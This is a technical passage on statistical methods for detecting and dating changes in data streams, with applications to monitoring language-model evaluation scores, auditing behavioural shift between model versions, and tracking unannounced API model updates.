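When the alarm does not come before the change, at least 95% of the sets contain the true date. The guarantee does not cover false alarms, and an analyst cannot tell from the set whether the alarm was false, so the accurate way to report the result is "if this alarm is real, the change came between these dates". In two of the simulations with a change at observation 500, 90% and 91% of sets contained the true date when the alarm came after the change. Among all alarms, only 55% and 51% did.

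Some detectors instead keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below ζ. Full coverage of at least $(1-\alpha)(1-\zeta)$ is then possible, but these detectors usually take longer to detect a change.

### Evidence against dates that are too early or too late

The method of Saha and Ramdas works with any detector that a computer can run on other data. By contrast, the interval of Chen, Wang and Samworth comes with their own detector. In the simplest version, the analyst knows the distributions before and after the change, $f_0$ and $f_1$. Write $\ell_i=f_1(X_i)/f_0(X_i)$ for how much likelier observation $X_i$ is under the new distribution than under the old one. The evidence against date $t$ is

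$$M_t=\max\left\{\max_{t\le n\le\tau}\frac{1}{\ell_t}\cdot\frac{1}{\ell_{t+1}}\cdots\frac{1}{\ell_n},\;\;\max_{n\le t-1}\ell_{t-1}\,\ell_{t-2}\cdots\ell_n\right\}.$$

The first product runs forward from $t$ and grows if the observations it covers still look like the old behaviour, which means that $t$ is too early. The second product runs backward from the observation just before $t$ and grows if the observations it covers already look like the new behaviour, which means that $t$ is too late.

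If $t$ is the true change point, each product is an e-value, a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one. This remains true if the analyst stops at a time that depends on the data, and a running measure with this property is called an e-process. The probability that an e-process ever reaches 40 is at most 1/40 (Ville's inequality), so the method still works when an alarm ends the record. With two e-processes, the probability that either reaches $2/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$.

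One more step gives conditional coverage. The error rate among alarms that do not precede the change is

$$\frac{P(T\notin C\text{ and }\tau\ge T)}{P(\tau\ge T)}.$$

To keep this below α, the test at date $t$ needs an error rate of α times the probability that no alarm comes before $t$ when nothing changes. Saha and Ramdas estimate that probability, $r_t$, by running the detector on simulated data without a change and counting how often it reaches $t$. The set then keeps every date up to the alarm for which

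$$M_t<\frac{2}{\alpha r_t}.$$

At α = 0.05, the threshold is 40 if $r_t=1$, 80 if $r_t=0.5$ and 400 if $r_t=0.1$. Late dates are harder to exclude because a false alarm would often have ended the record before then.

Suppose a model's pass rate falls from 90% to 70%. In the backward product, every failure multiplies the evidence by 0.3/0.1 = 3 and every pass multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. Four failures in a row just before $t$ give 81, which excludes $t$ at a threshold of 40 or 80, while three give only 27. At a threshold of 40, excluding a date that is too late takes on average about 24 responses from after the change, and excluding a date that is too early takes about 32 from before it. Raising the threshold to 80 adds only about five or six responses to each.

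Analysts rarely know both distributions. If they know only the old one, they can average the evidence over a range of possible new ones, or use an e-process that allows for any distribution in a broad class. If the old distribution is also uncertain, they need the worst case, which is the old distribution under which the detector is most likely to have raised a false alarm by any given date. For example, if the old pass rate is known to be at least 80% and the detector looks for falls, the worst case is a pass rate of exactly 80%. They then estimate $r_t$ using the worst case.

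### Coverage and length in simulations

Saha and Ramdas simulated normal observations whose mean rises by one standard deviation at observation 500. In the contaminated case, 1% of the observations came from a distribution with extreme outliers. The table shows averages over 500 runs, counting only alarms that came after the change. The last column uses a second version of the method, which replaces $2/(\alpha r_t)$ with thresholds found by simulating the evidence at each candidate date.

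| What the analyst knows | Target coverage | Actual coverage | Average number of dates | With simulated thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both distributions | 90% | 94.2% | 12.2 | 9.3 |
| The old one, and that the new mean is at least 0.75 | 92.5% | 96.9% | 16.2 | 14.3 |
| Old mean at most 0.25, new mean at least 0.75 | 90% | 98.2% | 23.8 | 24.5 |
| Both distributions, apart from 1% contamination | 90% | 94.8% | 13.6 | Not available |

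Coverage was above the target in every row, so the sets were somewhat longer than necessary. They were about twice as long when the two means were uncertain. The simulated thresholds shortened the sets when the old distribution was known, and they can account for correlation between observations if the analyst can simulate it, but they require a specific family of distributions and much more computing.

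For smaller shifts of 0.5 and 0.6 standard deviations, an older method by Yanhong Wu, designed for CUSUM detectors, covered the true date between 77% and 84% of the time, below its 90% target. Saha and Ramdas's method covered it 90% to 92% of the time with slightly shorter sets, which averaged 23 to 35 dates.

They also tried the method on film reviews that switched from mostly positive to mostly negative at review 500. The analyst knew only that the share of positive reviews began above 60% and ended below 40%. A language model labelled each review, and the alarm came at review 534. An analyst could handle scores from a model-based grader in the same way.

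The set of dates also gives an interval for the size of the shift. For each date in the set, the analyst computes an interval for the new level that is valid at any stopping time, then takes the union of these intervals. The union accounts for uncertainty about the date, unlike ordinary estimates computed at one chosen change point. An early alarm leaves few observations after the change, so the interval is wide.

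### Working without known distributions

The distribution-free method that Saha and Ramdas published in June 2026 does not require the analyst to specify the distribution of the data before or after the change. It assumes that the observations are exchangeable within each of these two groups, but the groups may depend on each other.

To check whether date $t$ is too early, the method ranks each observation from $t$ onwards among those since $t$, and converts the rank to a number $p$ between 0 and 1, with ties broken at random. If the change happened at $t$, these numbers are independent and uniform. If old observations come first and new ones follow, the new ones tend to rank consistently high or consistently low. The method measures this by multiplying together factors of the form

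$$1+\lambda(p-0.5),$$

where λ is between −1 and 1 and depends only on earlier ranks. The product is an e-process, so the result holds at the time of an alarm. A second product runs backward from $t-1$ to check whether $t$ is too late.

Each product has its own threshold of $1/(\alpha\hat r_t)$, where $\hat r_t$ again estimates the probability of no alarm before $t$ when nothing changes. If each direction has an error rate of 2.5%, the threshold is $40/\hat r_t$, as before, and the combined set has 95% conditional coverage.

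The method still needs $\hat r_t$, which depends on the detector:

- If the detector has a known limit ζ on its probability of a false alarm, $1-\zeta$ is a safe value.
- If the detector itself uses only ranks of this kind, its false alarms follow the same pattern whatever the data look like. The analyst can run it on random numbers.
- For other detectors, the analyst needs a separate sample of data from before the change, and reruns the detector on reorderings of that sample. If the sample has 1,000 observations, $\hat r_t$ is zero for later dates, so the method cannot exclude any of them.

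In the last two cases, the analyst has to run the detector on other data, which is impossible if a person raised the alarm after noticing something odd.

In one experiment, the images switched from the handwritten digit 3 to the digit 7 at image 400, and the 90% confidence set for the change was 395 to 400. When each group contained 20% of the other digit, the set was 396 to 407. In another experiment, the wines switched from white to red at bottle 400. Saha and Ramdas tested only for change points that were too early, and the earliest one left in the 90% set was bottle 387. A winery could therefore treat the first 386 bottles as unaffected. A developer could use the same approach to decide which earlier evaluation results are still valid after a change.

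A quick alarm can make the date of the change much less certain. In simulations with a two-standard-deviation shift at observation 4,500, a sensitive detector raised the alarm an average of 46 observations after the change, and its confidence sets averaged 131 dates. A detector with a threshold five times higher took an average of 58 observations, and its sets averaged 9 dates. These set sizes exclude alarms that came within about 34 observations of the change for the first detector and about 50 for the second, so part of the difference comes from the second detector's stricter cut-off. An analyst can also wait longer by deciding in advance to collect a fixed number of further responses after any alarm. The end of that extra sample is also a stopping time, so the guarantee still holds if the analyst estimates $\hat r_t$ for the combined rule.

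### A dozen release-level scores

With 12 releases and one score per release, there are 11 possible boundaries. If the releases are exchangeable on each side of the change, the analyst can use the reordering method of Hore and Ramdas. The number of possible reorderings then limits how short the confidence set can be. The table gives the 95% set computed with the plausibility score based on the best-fitting change point, for a shift so large that old and new scores never overlap.

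| True boundary | Boundaries in the set |
|---|---|
| After release 6 | 5 to 7 |
| After release 7 | 6 to 8 |
| After release 8 | 6 to 9 |
| After release 9 | 7 to 10 |
| After release 10 | 6 to 11 |
| After release 11 | All 11 |

If only the newest release differs, the confidence set includes every candidate date. For example, to test a change after release 1, the analyst shuffles the scores of releases 2 to 12. The one changed score comes last in 1 of every 11 orders, which gives a p-value of 0.09. No other candidate has a smaller p-value, so the analyst cannot reject any of them.

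A better score cannot remove this limit. Suppose the true boundary is after release 6 and the analyst tests the boundary after release 7. If the tested boundary were correct, the one unusual score among the first seven releases would be equally likely to fall in any of the seven places. A test that rejects 5% of the time on average across those places can reject at most 35% of the time when the unusual score is in the last place, as it is here. Any distribution-free 95% set therefore includes this wrong boundary at least 65% of the time, however large the shift.

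A steady trend violates the exchangeability assumption because later releases tend to score higher than earlier ones, even on the same side of the boundary. Testing all releases on the same items is less of a problem. It makes the two sides dependent, but the proof requires only that shuffling releases within each side leaves the joint distribution unchanged, which is still true if every pair of releases is equally correlated.

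Choosing the metric from the data also weakens the guarantee. To cover any choice among 20 metrics, the analyst can build each set at the 99.75% level. Even a perfectly clear shift after release 6 then leaves boundaries 2 to 10 in the set, nine of the 11. The analyst can instead treat all 20 scores of a release as one observation, as Hore and Ramdas do with images. The set is then for the date of a single change in the whole suite, and the analyst need not choose a metric first.

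After an alarm, Saha and Ramdas's rank-based method needs even more releases. Each factor in its product is at most 1.5, so the product needs at least ten factors to reach 40. With 12 releases, the method could exclude only dates near the start or end of the record.

Confidence sets can be far shorter when the distributions are known. If the scores are normal and the shift is two standard deviations, each release adds about 2 to the natural logarithm of the evidence on average. Excluding a wrong date requires evidence of 40, which has a logarithm of 3.7, so about two releases are enough. However, the analyst needs to know the old level, the new level and the ordinary variation between releases, and a dozen scores give only rough estimates of them.

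### Thousands of responses with known release boundaries

Individual responses provide much more information, and the release dates reduce the number of possible change points. If 12 releases each answer 1,000 prompts, there are 11,999 places where the responses could change, but only 11 if the model's behaviour changes only when the developer ships a release.

The analyst can test only those 11 release boundaries, or build the full set and keep only the boundaries in it. Both methods use the same threshold and give the same result. Coverage is also unchanged, because the true date is still one of the candidates. The film-review set, which runs from 326 to 463, would contain at most one boundary if each release had 500 responses.

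The same applies after an alarm. Suppose the pass rate falls from 83% to 77% and the analyst knows both rates. Excluding a wrong date takes about 340 responses from before the change or 315 from after it, so the full set covers several hundred responses. But the previous release began 1,000 responses before the change. At that date, the logarithm of the evidence averages about 10.9, well above the 3.7 needed for a threshold of 40, and the method excludes the date about 95% of the time. If $r_t$ is 0.5, the logarithm has to reach 4.4, which makes little difference.

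This works only if the true date is on the list. Since providers sometimes update a model without notice, the analyst should also report the full set. If it contains no release boundary, the assumptions may be wrong, and an unannounced update is one possible explanation.

The responses on each side of the candidate boundary also have to be exchangeable. If every release answers the same prompts in the same order, the difficult prompts produce failures at regular intervals, and shuffling all the responses on one side destroys that pattern. The analyst can instead shuffle each prompt's results separately, moving them only between releases on the same side. If the candidate boundary is the true one, each prompt has a constant pass rate on each side, so these reorderings are equally likely even when the prompts differ in difficulty.

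### When several releases each changed something

All these methods assume a single change. Suppose the pass rate is 83% for releases 1 to 4, 80% for releases 5 to 8 and 74% for releases 9 to 12. To test the boundary after release 8, the analyst assumes releases 1 to 8 behave alike. With 1,000 responses per release, the earlier fall from 83% to 80% is about 3.5 standard errors, so a good test rejects this boundary. It also rejects the boundary after release 4, because the later fall is more than six standard errors. Every other boundary also has a change on at least one side, so the confidence set is likely to be empty.

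With only 50 responses per release, the earlier fall is 0.8 standard errors, so the boundary after release 8 will usually stay in the set and the analyst may report it as the only change. The mistake is easier to detect with more data. If exactly one change occurred, at a release boundary, a 95% set is empty at most 5% of the time, so an empty set is good evidence that this assumption is false.

Hore and Ramdas outline an extension to several changes, but because the release boundaries are known, the analyst can more simply compare each release with the next and apply a Bonferroni correction for 11 tests, which requires a difference of 2.84 standard errors. This method is valid however many releases changed. Each comparison uses less data, so with 1,000 unpaired responses per release the method requires a difference of about five points. It would probably detect the fall from 80% to 74% but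 miss the fall from 83% to 80%.

Both approaches count any real difference between releases as a change, so with enough responses the single-change set will be empty and most of the 11 comparisons will be significant. To estimate when an unusual shift happened, the analyst has to treat each release as one observation. Collecting more responses then makes each score more precise, but the record still has only 12 observations. If the shift is at the newest release, the distribution-free set still contains all 11 boundaries.

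## Monitoring many metrics and reporting the ones that moved

An analyst who monitors a suite of metrics checks every one each time new scores arrive (each check is a "look") and at some point reports the ones that seem to have changed. There is one look per release when scores are release-level, and there might be one per daily batch when the data is a stream of responses from one version.

In *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (posted January 2025, revised October 2026), Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that if a monitor has a finite average run length and the analyst reports at the first alarm, the FDR and the family-wise error rate are both one when nothing has changed. Any chance of waiting forever for a false alarm would make the average wait infinite, so a finite average run length guarantees that one will eventually come. An analyst who waits for it always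 has something to report, and everything in the report is false because no metric has changed. A higher threshold might delay the first false alarm to an average of 10,000 looks, but the report would still be entirely false.

One option is to limit the FDR at all times and for all possible change dates. Halme and Koivunen (2026) point out in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that this requires keeping the probability of ever raising a false alarm below the same limit, which makes the average run length infinite. Early methods of this kind raised their thresholds over time, so they could take a very long time to detect a late change.

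### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas instead allow the error to grow with the time spent monitoring. They define error over patience as

$$\mathrm{EOP}=\sup_{\text{change points}}\;\sup_{\tau}\;\frac{\text{error at }\tau}{E[\tau]},$$

where τ is any stopping time with a finite expected value, and the error can be the FDR, the family-wise error rate or the expected number of false findings. If the EOP for the FDR is at most α, the FDR is at most αB for every stopping rule with an expected duration of at most B looks.

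Keeping the EOP at or below α also guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α, because the FDR at the first alarm is one when nothing has changed. The reverse does not hold. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that raises a false alarm at look 1 with probability one half and otherwise at look 7. Its average run length is 4, but an analyst who stops at look 1 has an FDR of 0.5, so the EOP is at least 0.5 instead of 0.25. An EOP of α rules out such frequent early alarms because it keeps the probability of a false alarm by look $t$ to at most αt.

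The restriction makes an immediate change harder to detect at the first look. Ramdas compares two monitors with an average run length of 100. One has a 10% false-alarm probability at the first look and detects an immediate shift of one standard deviation there 39% of the time. With EOP control, that detection rate can be at most 9%. But the first monitor must then use a stricter threshold, and its worst-case average delay is 11.5 looks, compared with 10.8 for the other.

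An average run length also applies only when no metric in the suite changes. Suppose that at most two metrics ever change and the analyst waits until five are on the list. At least three of the five are false detections, so an EOP of α means the expected wait is at least 0.6/α.

### Building an e-detector from likelihood ratios

The methods that control EOP keep one e-detector per metric. An e-detector is a nonnegative running measure of evidence $M_t$ that starts at zero. If the metric has not changed, $E[M_\tau]\le E[\tau]$ at every stopping time $\tau$, so the e-detector's expected value may grow by one per look, whereas an e-process's must stay at or below one.

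To build one, let $L_t$ be the probability of the scores at look $t$ under the new behaviour divided by their probability under the old. Its average is one as long as the old behaviour continues. There are two standard ways to accumulate these ratios:

$$M_t^{\mathrm{SR}}=(M_{t-1}+1)\,L_t,\qquad M_t^{\mathrm{CUSUM}}=\max(M_{t-1},1)\,L_t.$$

SR stands for Shiryaev–Roberts. Adding one before multiplying raises the expected value by exactly one per look, which gives the inequality above. The second version is also called CUSUM, like the score for fixed records, but it uses likelihood ratios.

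In the earlier example, where the pass rate falls from 90% to 70%, a failure has a ratio of 3 and a pass has 0.78. If each look is one response, a pass followed by two failures gives the SR detector values of 0.78, 5.3 and 19. The final value is the sum of the evidence for a change at the first response (7), the second (9) and the third (3). The CUSUM detector keeps only the largest of these, 9. Both detectors start a new product at every look, so a long run of evidence against earlier changes does not count against a late one.

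The guarantee depends on knowing the old behaviour well. For a two-standard-deviation shift in normal scores, the ratio is $e^{2x-2}$, where $x$ is the score's distance from the old level in standard deviations. The guarantee fails if the true level is half a standard deviation higher than assumed, because the ratio then averages 2.7 instead of 1. It also fails if the true standard deviation is 1.5 times the assumed one, because the ratio then averages 12.

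An analyst who knows only that scores are symmetric around the old level can use a factor of 1.5 for a score above that level and 0.5 for one below. This works with heavy-tailed noise, but evidence grows slowly. Starting from zero, the SR detector needs 21 consecutive scores above the old level to reach 10,000.

### Two reporting rules

With D metrics, e-Bonferroni reports every metric whose detector is at least D/α. The other rule, e-Benjamini–Hochberg or e-BH, sorts the detectors from largest to smallest and finds the largest $r$ for which

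$$M_t^{[r]}\ge\frac{D}{\alpha r},$$

where $M_t^{[r]}$ is the $r$-th largest. It then reports the top $r$ metrics. The threshold falls as more metrics show evidence.

If e-BH reports $r$ metrics, each has a detector value $M$ of at least $D/(\alpha r)$. Each false finding adds $1/r$ to the false share of the report, and $1/r$ is at most $\alpha M/D$ for that metric. The false share is therefore at most $\alpha/D$ times the sum of the detector values of all unchanged metrics. There are at most $D$ unchanged metrics, and each has a detector with an expected value of at most $E[\tau]$, so the FDR is at most $\alpha E[\tau]$. The same argument shows that e-Bonferroni keeps the expected number of false findings below $\alpha E[\tau]$, which is a stricter requirement. Neither proof requires the metrics to be independent.

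### Twenty metrics and fifty looks

With 20 metrics, an expected monitoring period of 50 looks and an FDR budget of 0.10, α = 0.10/50 = 0.002. The e-BH threshold is 20/0.002 = 10,000 for reporting a single metric and falls to 2,500 each for reporting four. If four detectors are at 6,000, 4,000, 3,000 and 2,600, e-BH would report all four metrics, while e-Bonferroni would report none.

Monitoring must actually last no more than 50 looks on average. An analyst can ensure this by stopping at the first report or at look 50, whichever comes first. An analyst who waits indefinitely for an alarm should expect to wait at least 500 looks if nothing changes, which makes the bound on the FDR useless. Even with the limit, the budget doesn't mean that 90% of reports are correct, because if nothing changes, at most 10% of monitoring periods end in a report, but all of those reports are false.

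Evidence grows exponentially after a change. If the analyst has correctly specified a shift of μ standard deviations, the natural logarithm of the evidence rises by μ²/2 per look on average. Halme and Koivunen give the usual approximation for the delay as the logarithm of the threshold divided by this rate.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Typical factor per release | Releases to reach 10,000 | Releases to reach 2,500 |
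|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 18.4 | 15.6 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 90 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

These are averages for one metric, and the slowest of several takes longer. If four independent metrics each shift by two standard deviations, the probability that all four have reached 2,500 after seven releases is about 60%. For 10,000, it is about 45%. A single metric has to shift by about 4.3 standard deviations to have an even chance of being reported at the first release.

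Shortening the period helps little. With 12 looks instead of 50, the single-metric threshold falls to 2,400, which shortens the detection delay for a two-standard-deviation shift by less than one release. Another method could not do much better either. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that, for independent metrics with normal noise and a very small α, no rule with the same EOP can have a worst-case average delay much below $2\ln(1/\alpha)/\mu^2$. Both of their rules approach this limit. Naming a metric still requires evidence about that metric, even when there is evidence that others changed.

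Testing a stream of responses is much faster than comparing releases. If the pass rate falls from 83% to 77% and the analyst sends 100 freshly drawn prompts a day, a single metric needs about eight days to reach a threshold of 10,000 and about seven to reach 2,500. A release tested on 1,000 fresh prompts would pass 10,000 immediately about 70% of the time. But this shows only that the pass rate moved. To claim that the shift was unusual, the analyst still needs the slower release-level figures.

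### What the simulations found

Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 independent metrics for up to 400 looks with an error budget of 5%, so the single-metric threshold was 800,000. No metrics changed in one setting, while 50 metrics shifted by half a standard deviation at look 101 in another. The analyst stopped at the first report.

They compared their rules with an older method by Gandy and Lau, which controls the FDR at each fixed look, and with a version of it that divides the error budget by 400. They also included two Bayesian methods that assume half the metrics will change, after 100 looks on average. The looser one keeps the average probability of no change among the reported metrics at or below 5%. The stricter one lowers this limit when it reports only a few metrics.

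| Method | FDR, no changes | FDR, 50 changes | True findings in first report | Looks from change to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-BH | 2.7% | 0.3% | 2.1 | 29 |
| e-Bonferroni | 2.7% | 0.3% | 1.1 | 30 |
| Gandy–Lau, fixed-look | 91% | 62% | 1.2 | 12 |
| Gandy–Lau, budget divided by 400 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.8 | 38 |
| Bayesian, stricter | 2.9% | 0.9% | 2.0 | 27 |
| Bayesian, looser | 95% | 69% | 0.4 | 9 |

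The last column leaves out runs with a report before the change, which is why the methods with the most false reports look fast. When nothing changed, the fixed-look version of Gandy–Lau had an FDR of about 5% at looks 100, 200 and 400, as guaranteed. Checking at the first alarm instead raised the FDR to 91%. When the changes did follow the assumed distribution of dates, the looser Bayesian method had an FDR of 3.8% and took half as long as e-BH to report.

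The first report came early because only the fastest of 50 metrics had to reach the threshold, and it named only one or two of them. e-BH took 77 looks to have 80% of the changed metrics on the list at once, and e-Bonferroni took 112. With ten changed metrics, they took 85 and 104, so the advantage of e-BH's falling threshold grows with the number of metrics that change. Separate detectors with no correction for the number of metrics took 61 to 68 looks, but raised a false alarm in 97% of the runs without a change.

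The error rates also stayed well below 5% at the looks examined when the noise was heavy-tailed and correlated between metrics, and when each count depended on the previous one. The detectors in those runs used either signs or the exact likelihood, so the runs did not test what happens when the analyst's model of the old behaviour is wrong.

It is easier to detect that some metrics have changed than to identify which ones. Dandapanthula and Ramdas set several methods to an average run length of about 1,000 and shifted 25 of 50 metrics by 0.4 standard deviations. Methods that pool evidence across metrics raised an alarm after 8 or 9 looks, while e-BH, which identifies the metrics that changed, took 27. A developer could start investigating after a pooled alarm and wait for e-BH before naming any metrics.

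### Fixed reporting dates and e-processes

If the reporting dates are set in advance, as for a quarterly review, the analyst can divide each detector's value by the number of looks so far to get an e-value. Applying e-BH to these e-values keeps the FDR within the budget at each of those dates. For 20 metrics and a budget of 0.10, the threshold for reporting a single metric at look $t$ is $200t$, which is 200 at the first look and reaches 10,000 at look 50.

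*Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025) extends this method to sets of streams that grow and shrink. An analyst could add or retire metrics, as long as the decision does not depend on future scores and the number in use stays within a limit set beforehand. The guarantee still does not cover a report at the first alarm. In the 400-look simulation without changes, the method's FDR was 0.15% at look 400 and 5.9% at the first report.

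The other alternative gives up a finite average run length. The analyst replaces each e-detector with an e-process, which divides a total weight of one among the possible change dates. e-BH then keeps the FDR within the budget at any stopping time. With 20 metrics and a budget of 0.10, a metric's e-process must reach 200 for that metric to be reported alone. If a change at look $j$ has weight $1/(j(j+1))$, the evidence from that look onwards must reach $200j(j+1)$ to be enough on its own, which is 6,000 for a change at look 5, 31,200 at look 12 and 510,000 at look 50. For a two-standard-deviation shift at these looks, the delays are about 4.4, 5.2 and 6.6 releases respectively, compared with 4.6 for the e-detector.

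For a short record of releases, then, the e-process has little disadvantage. If the analyst will certainly stop by look 50, giving each look a weight of 1/50 makes the requirement at most 10,000 at every look, the same as for the e-detector. The e-detector is better for open-ended monitoring because it can detect a change at look 500 as easily as one at look 5. Its error bound is also tighter when monitoring ends early.

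### Who knows what when the report is made

These guarantees require each detector to stay valid when the decision to stop uses information from all the metrics. A detector that is valid on its own may fail this condition. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) gives an example with a fair coin. An e-process multiplies its value by 1.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails, and a second stream reveals each toss one step early. The analyst takes the second toss only when it will be heads. The four equally likely final values are 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.5. Their average is 1.25, so the result is no longer an e-value, which must have an expected value of at most 1.

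Something similar can happen in a suite if an automatic grader scores responses immediately and human graders score the same responses a week later. The automatic scores partly predict the human scores, so an analyst who expects an unfavourable result can report before it arrives. Waiting until every metric for a look is complete removes this problem.

Wang and colleagues prove that separately built e-processes satisfy the condition if the results at each look are independent of all earlier results, given known circumstances such as the choice of prompts. Metrics may depend on one another in any way within a look, for example through a shared grader, but noise that carries over from one release to the next can violate the condition. When the condition fails, the FDR of e-BH with e-processes can reach up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/D times its target, where D is the number of metrics. For 20 metrics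 this factor is 3.6, so the FDR could be as high as 36% with a target of 10%.

Complaints and transcripts can also influence when the analyst reports. They are harmless if, given their contents, the next likelihood ratio of an unchanged metric still averages at most one. Complaints about last month's conversations usually meet this condition when the next look uses fresh prompts. Ramdas proves that outside information unrelated to the scores never invalidates an e-detector. Information that helps predict future scores can invalidate it, such as transcripts of responses that the grader has not yet marked, or complaints from early testers of the next release.

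Ramdas illustrates the damage with a monitor whose false alarm is equally likely to come at look 5 or look 15. If the analyst knows only whether the alarm has sounded, the chance of seeing it before stopping is at most a tenth of the expected number of looks. Suppose instead that the analyst learns at look 1 when the alarm will come, waits for it if it is due at look 5, and otherwise stops at once. The analyst then takes 3 looks on average, so the limit should be 30%, but sees a false alarm 50% of the time.

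E-processes have a remedy that works for any outside information. The analyst takes the highest value so far, $m$, and applies an adjuster, a function that shrinks $m$ enough to compensate for that information. With one such adjuster, $\sqrt m-1$, the e-process of a single metric in the example must reach 201², or about 40,400, instead of 200. With equal weights over 50 looks, a two-standard-deviation shift takes about 7.3 releases to detect instead of 4.6. The adjuster corrects only for the timing of the report, not for a metric that someone invents after reading the complaints.

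### Dates and permanent lists

A metric on the list counts as a correct finding if it changed at any earlier look. Listing a metric at release 12 therefore doesn't show that release 12 changed it, and metrics listed together may have changed at different releases. Dating each change requires a separate confidence set. The theory also allows only one change per metric, so a metric that changed at release 5 still counts as changed even if release 9 reverses the change.

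The guarantee covers only the current list. A metric can drop off when its detector's value falls, and e-BH has no proven error limit for a list that keeps every metric it ever reported. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025, *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*) argue that collecting more data should never make a researcher lose a finding. They tested a version of e-BH that uses the highest value each e-process has reached. In an example with two dependent e-processes and no real effects, the FDR was about 1.08 times the intended limit. It stayed below the limit in a simulation with 200 hypotheses, so the excess may often be small or absent. Adjusters restore the guarantee for e-processes, but Tavyrikov and colleagues found that they noticeably reduce power.

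e-Bonferroni is safer for a permanent list. An inequality that Ramdas proves limits the probability that an unchanged metric's detector has ever reached D/α to $\alpha E[\tau]/D$. Adding this up over D metrics gives at most $\alpha E[\tau]$ false entries on average, even if the analyst never removes one. In the example with 20 metrics and 50 looks, this is 0.10 false entries, at the price of a threshold that stays at 10,000 however many metrics have moved.

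## How changes between models are detected and dated in practice

People who look for changes in language models differ in what they choose after seeing the data. An auditor who compares two named versions on one behaviour chooses nothing after seeing the scores. A customer watching for unannounced updates also has to use the scores to find the date of a change. Researchers who study progress across many releases use the scores to look for a date and, often, for the metrics that changed then.

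### Two named versions and one behaviour

Suppose a regulator certified a model and later wants to check that the service still behaves the same way. The test in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) sends each new prompt to both the certified and current versions and scores both responses between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity.

Their test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1. For each prompt, the wealth is multiplied by

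$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}},$$

where $b$ and $b'$ are the scores of the old and new versions and ε is the tolerance. The function φ is the bet. A small neural network learns it from earlier prompts only, because a bet placed after seeing the scores could always win. Its values stay between −1/2 and 1/2, so the wealth never becomes negative.

If ε is zero and the score distributions are the same, the factor averages one and the wealth is an e-process. An auditor who rejects the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level, therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false positive, however often they look.

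In the earlier example with 500 items, the old release alone passed 55 items and the new one alone passed 25. Suppose φ is 0.2 for a pass and −0.2 for a failure. Each of the 55 items multiplies the wealth by 1.4, each of the 25 multiplies it by 0.6, and the other items leave it unchanged. The final wealth is about 309, so the test rejects.

With a tolerance, the null hypothesis is that the distance between the two distributions is at most ε. The distance is the largest difference in average φ that any permitted bet can produce. The numerator then averages at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds $e^\varepsilon$, so the guarantee still holds. If bets stay between −0.2 and 0.2, ε = 0.01 allows the pass rate to change by 2.5 points. Over 500 items, this tolerance reduces the wealth from 309 to about 2. The auditor can then say that the pass rate changed, but not that it changed by more than 2.5 points.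 Setting ε to the usual distance between releases would test whether a change is larger than usual.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on harmful answers and saved ten versions of each during training. With its tolerance for change set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs. When both sets of responses came from the same original model, the false-positive rate stayed below 5%. But there were only 24 runs per model, so this means at most one false positive for each, and a test with a true false-positive rate of 10% would achieve that 29% of the time. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence for the test's false-positive guarantee than the proof is.

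Fine-tuning Llama 3 on five unrelated groups of tasks made its responses more toxic. With ε set to the estimated distance between Llama 3 at two sampling settings, the test flagged all five versions in every run. In a translation audit, ε was set to the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from a multilingual model in nearly every run after 100 prompts. For a larger pair of models, adding worked examples improved translation about as much as switching models did, and the test did not reject in any of ten runs.

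An ε estimated this way from a small sample may be stricter than the auditor intended, because for some fine-tuned versions the estimated distance kept rising as the network trained on more data.

The auditor names both versions and the behaviour in advance, so the test does not have to select a date. An analyst who runs it on all 220 neighbouring comparisons in a table of 20 metrics and 12 releases, then reports the strongest result, needs a wealth of 4,400 instead of 20. In the example, that takes about 730 items instead of 260. The version without a tolerance can also test several behaviours together, but a rejection then does not show which one changed. For separate tolerances, Richter and colleagues suggest separate tests with a Bonferroni correction.

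*Who Drifted* (2026) examines whether changes in scores come from the system under test or from the model that grades it. An ordinary z-test, repeated after every observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of streams without a change on one data set and 67% on another. An e-process, which protects against repeated looks, raised one in 3% using the same observations, and still detected each kind of drift in at least 83% of streams.

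### Unannounced changes to a model service

Customers usually reach a model through an endpoint, an address where a provider serves it. Monitoring an endpoint is like monitoring responses from one version, except that the date of any change is unknown.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect model changes. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. The method sends the letter "x", requests one token and records these log probabilities. They vary slightly even when the model is unchanged, partly because the server processes other requests at the same time. To compare two periods, the method averages each token's log probability within each period, takes the absolute difference between the two averages, and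 averages these differences over all tokens. Shuffling the responses between the periods gives a p-value.

For a controlled comparison, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models, some with only one step of fine-tuning. They measured how often an altered model produced a larger test statistic than an unaltered one. The average was 92% for log probabilities, 88% for a 100-question algebra test and 67% for a method that compares longer responses. At the prices they assumed, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $332 with the algebra test and $146 with the comparison of longer responses.

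They then queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. For this monitoring, they replaced the p-value with a stricter rule that compares two adjacent windows of 24 responses. It flags a change if the statistic is at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean and is also above 1.0. The first condition prevents repeated alarms at noisy endpoints, and the second excludes small shifts at stable ones. The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

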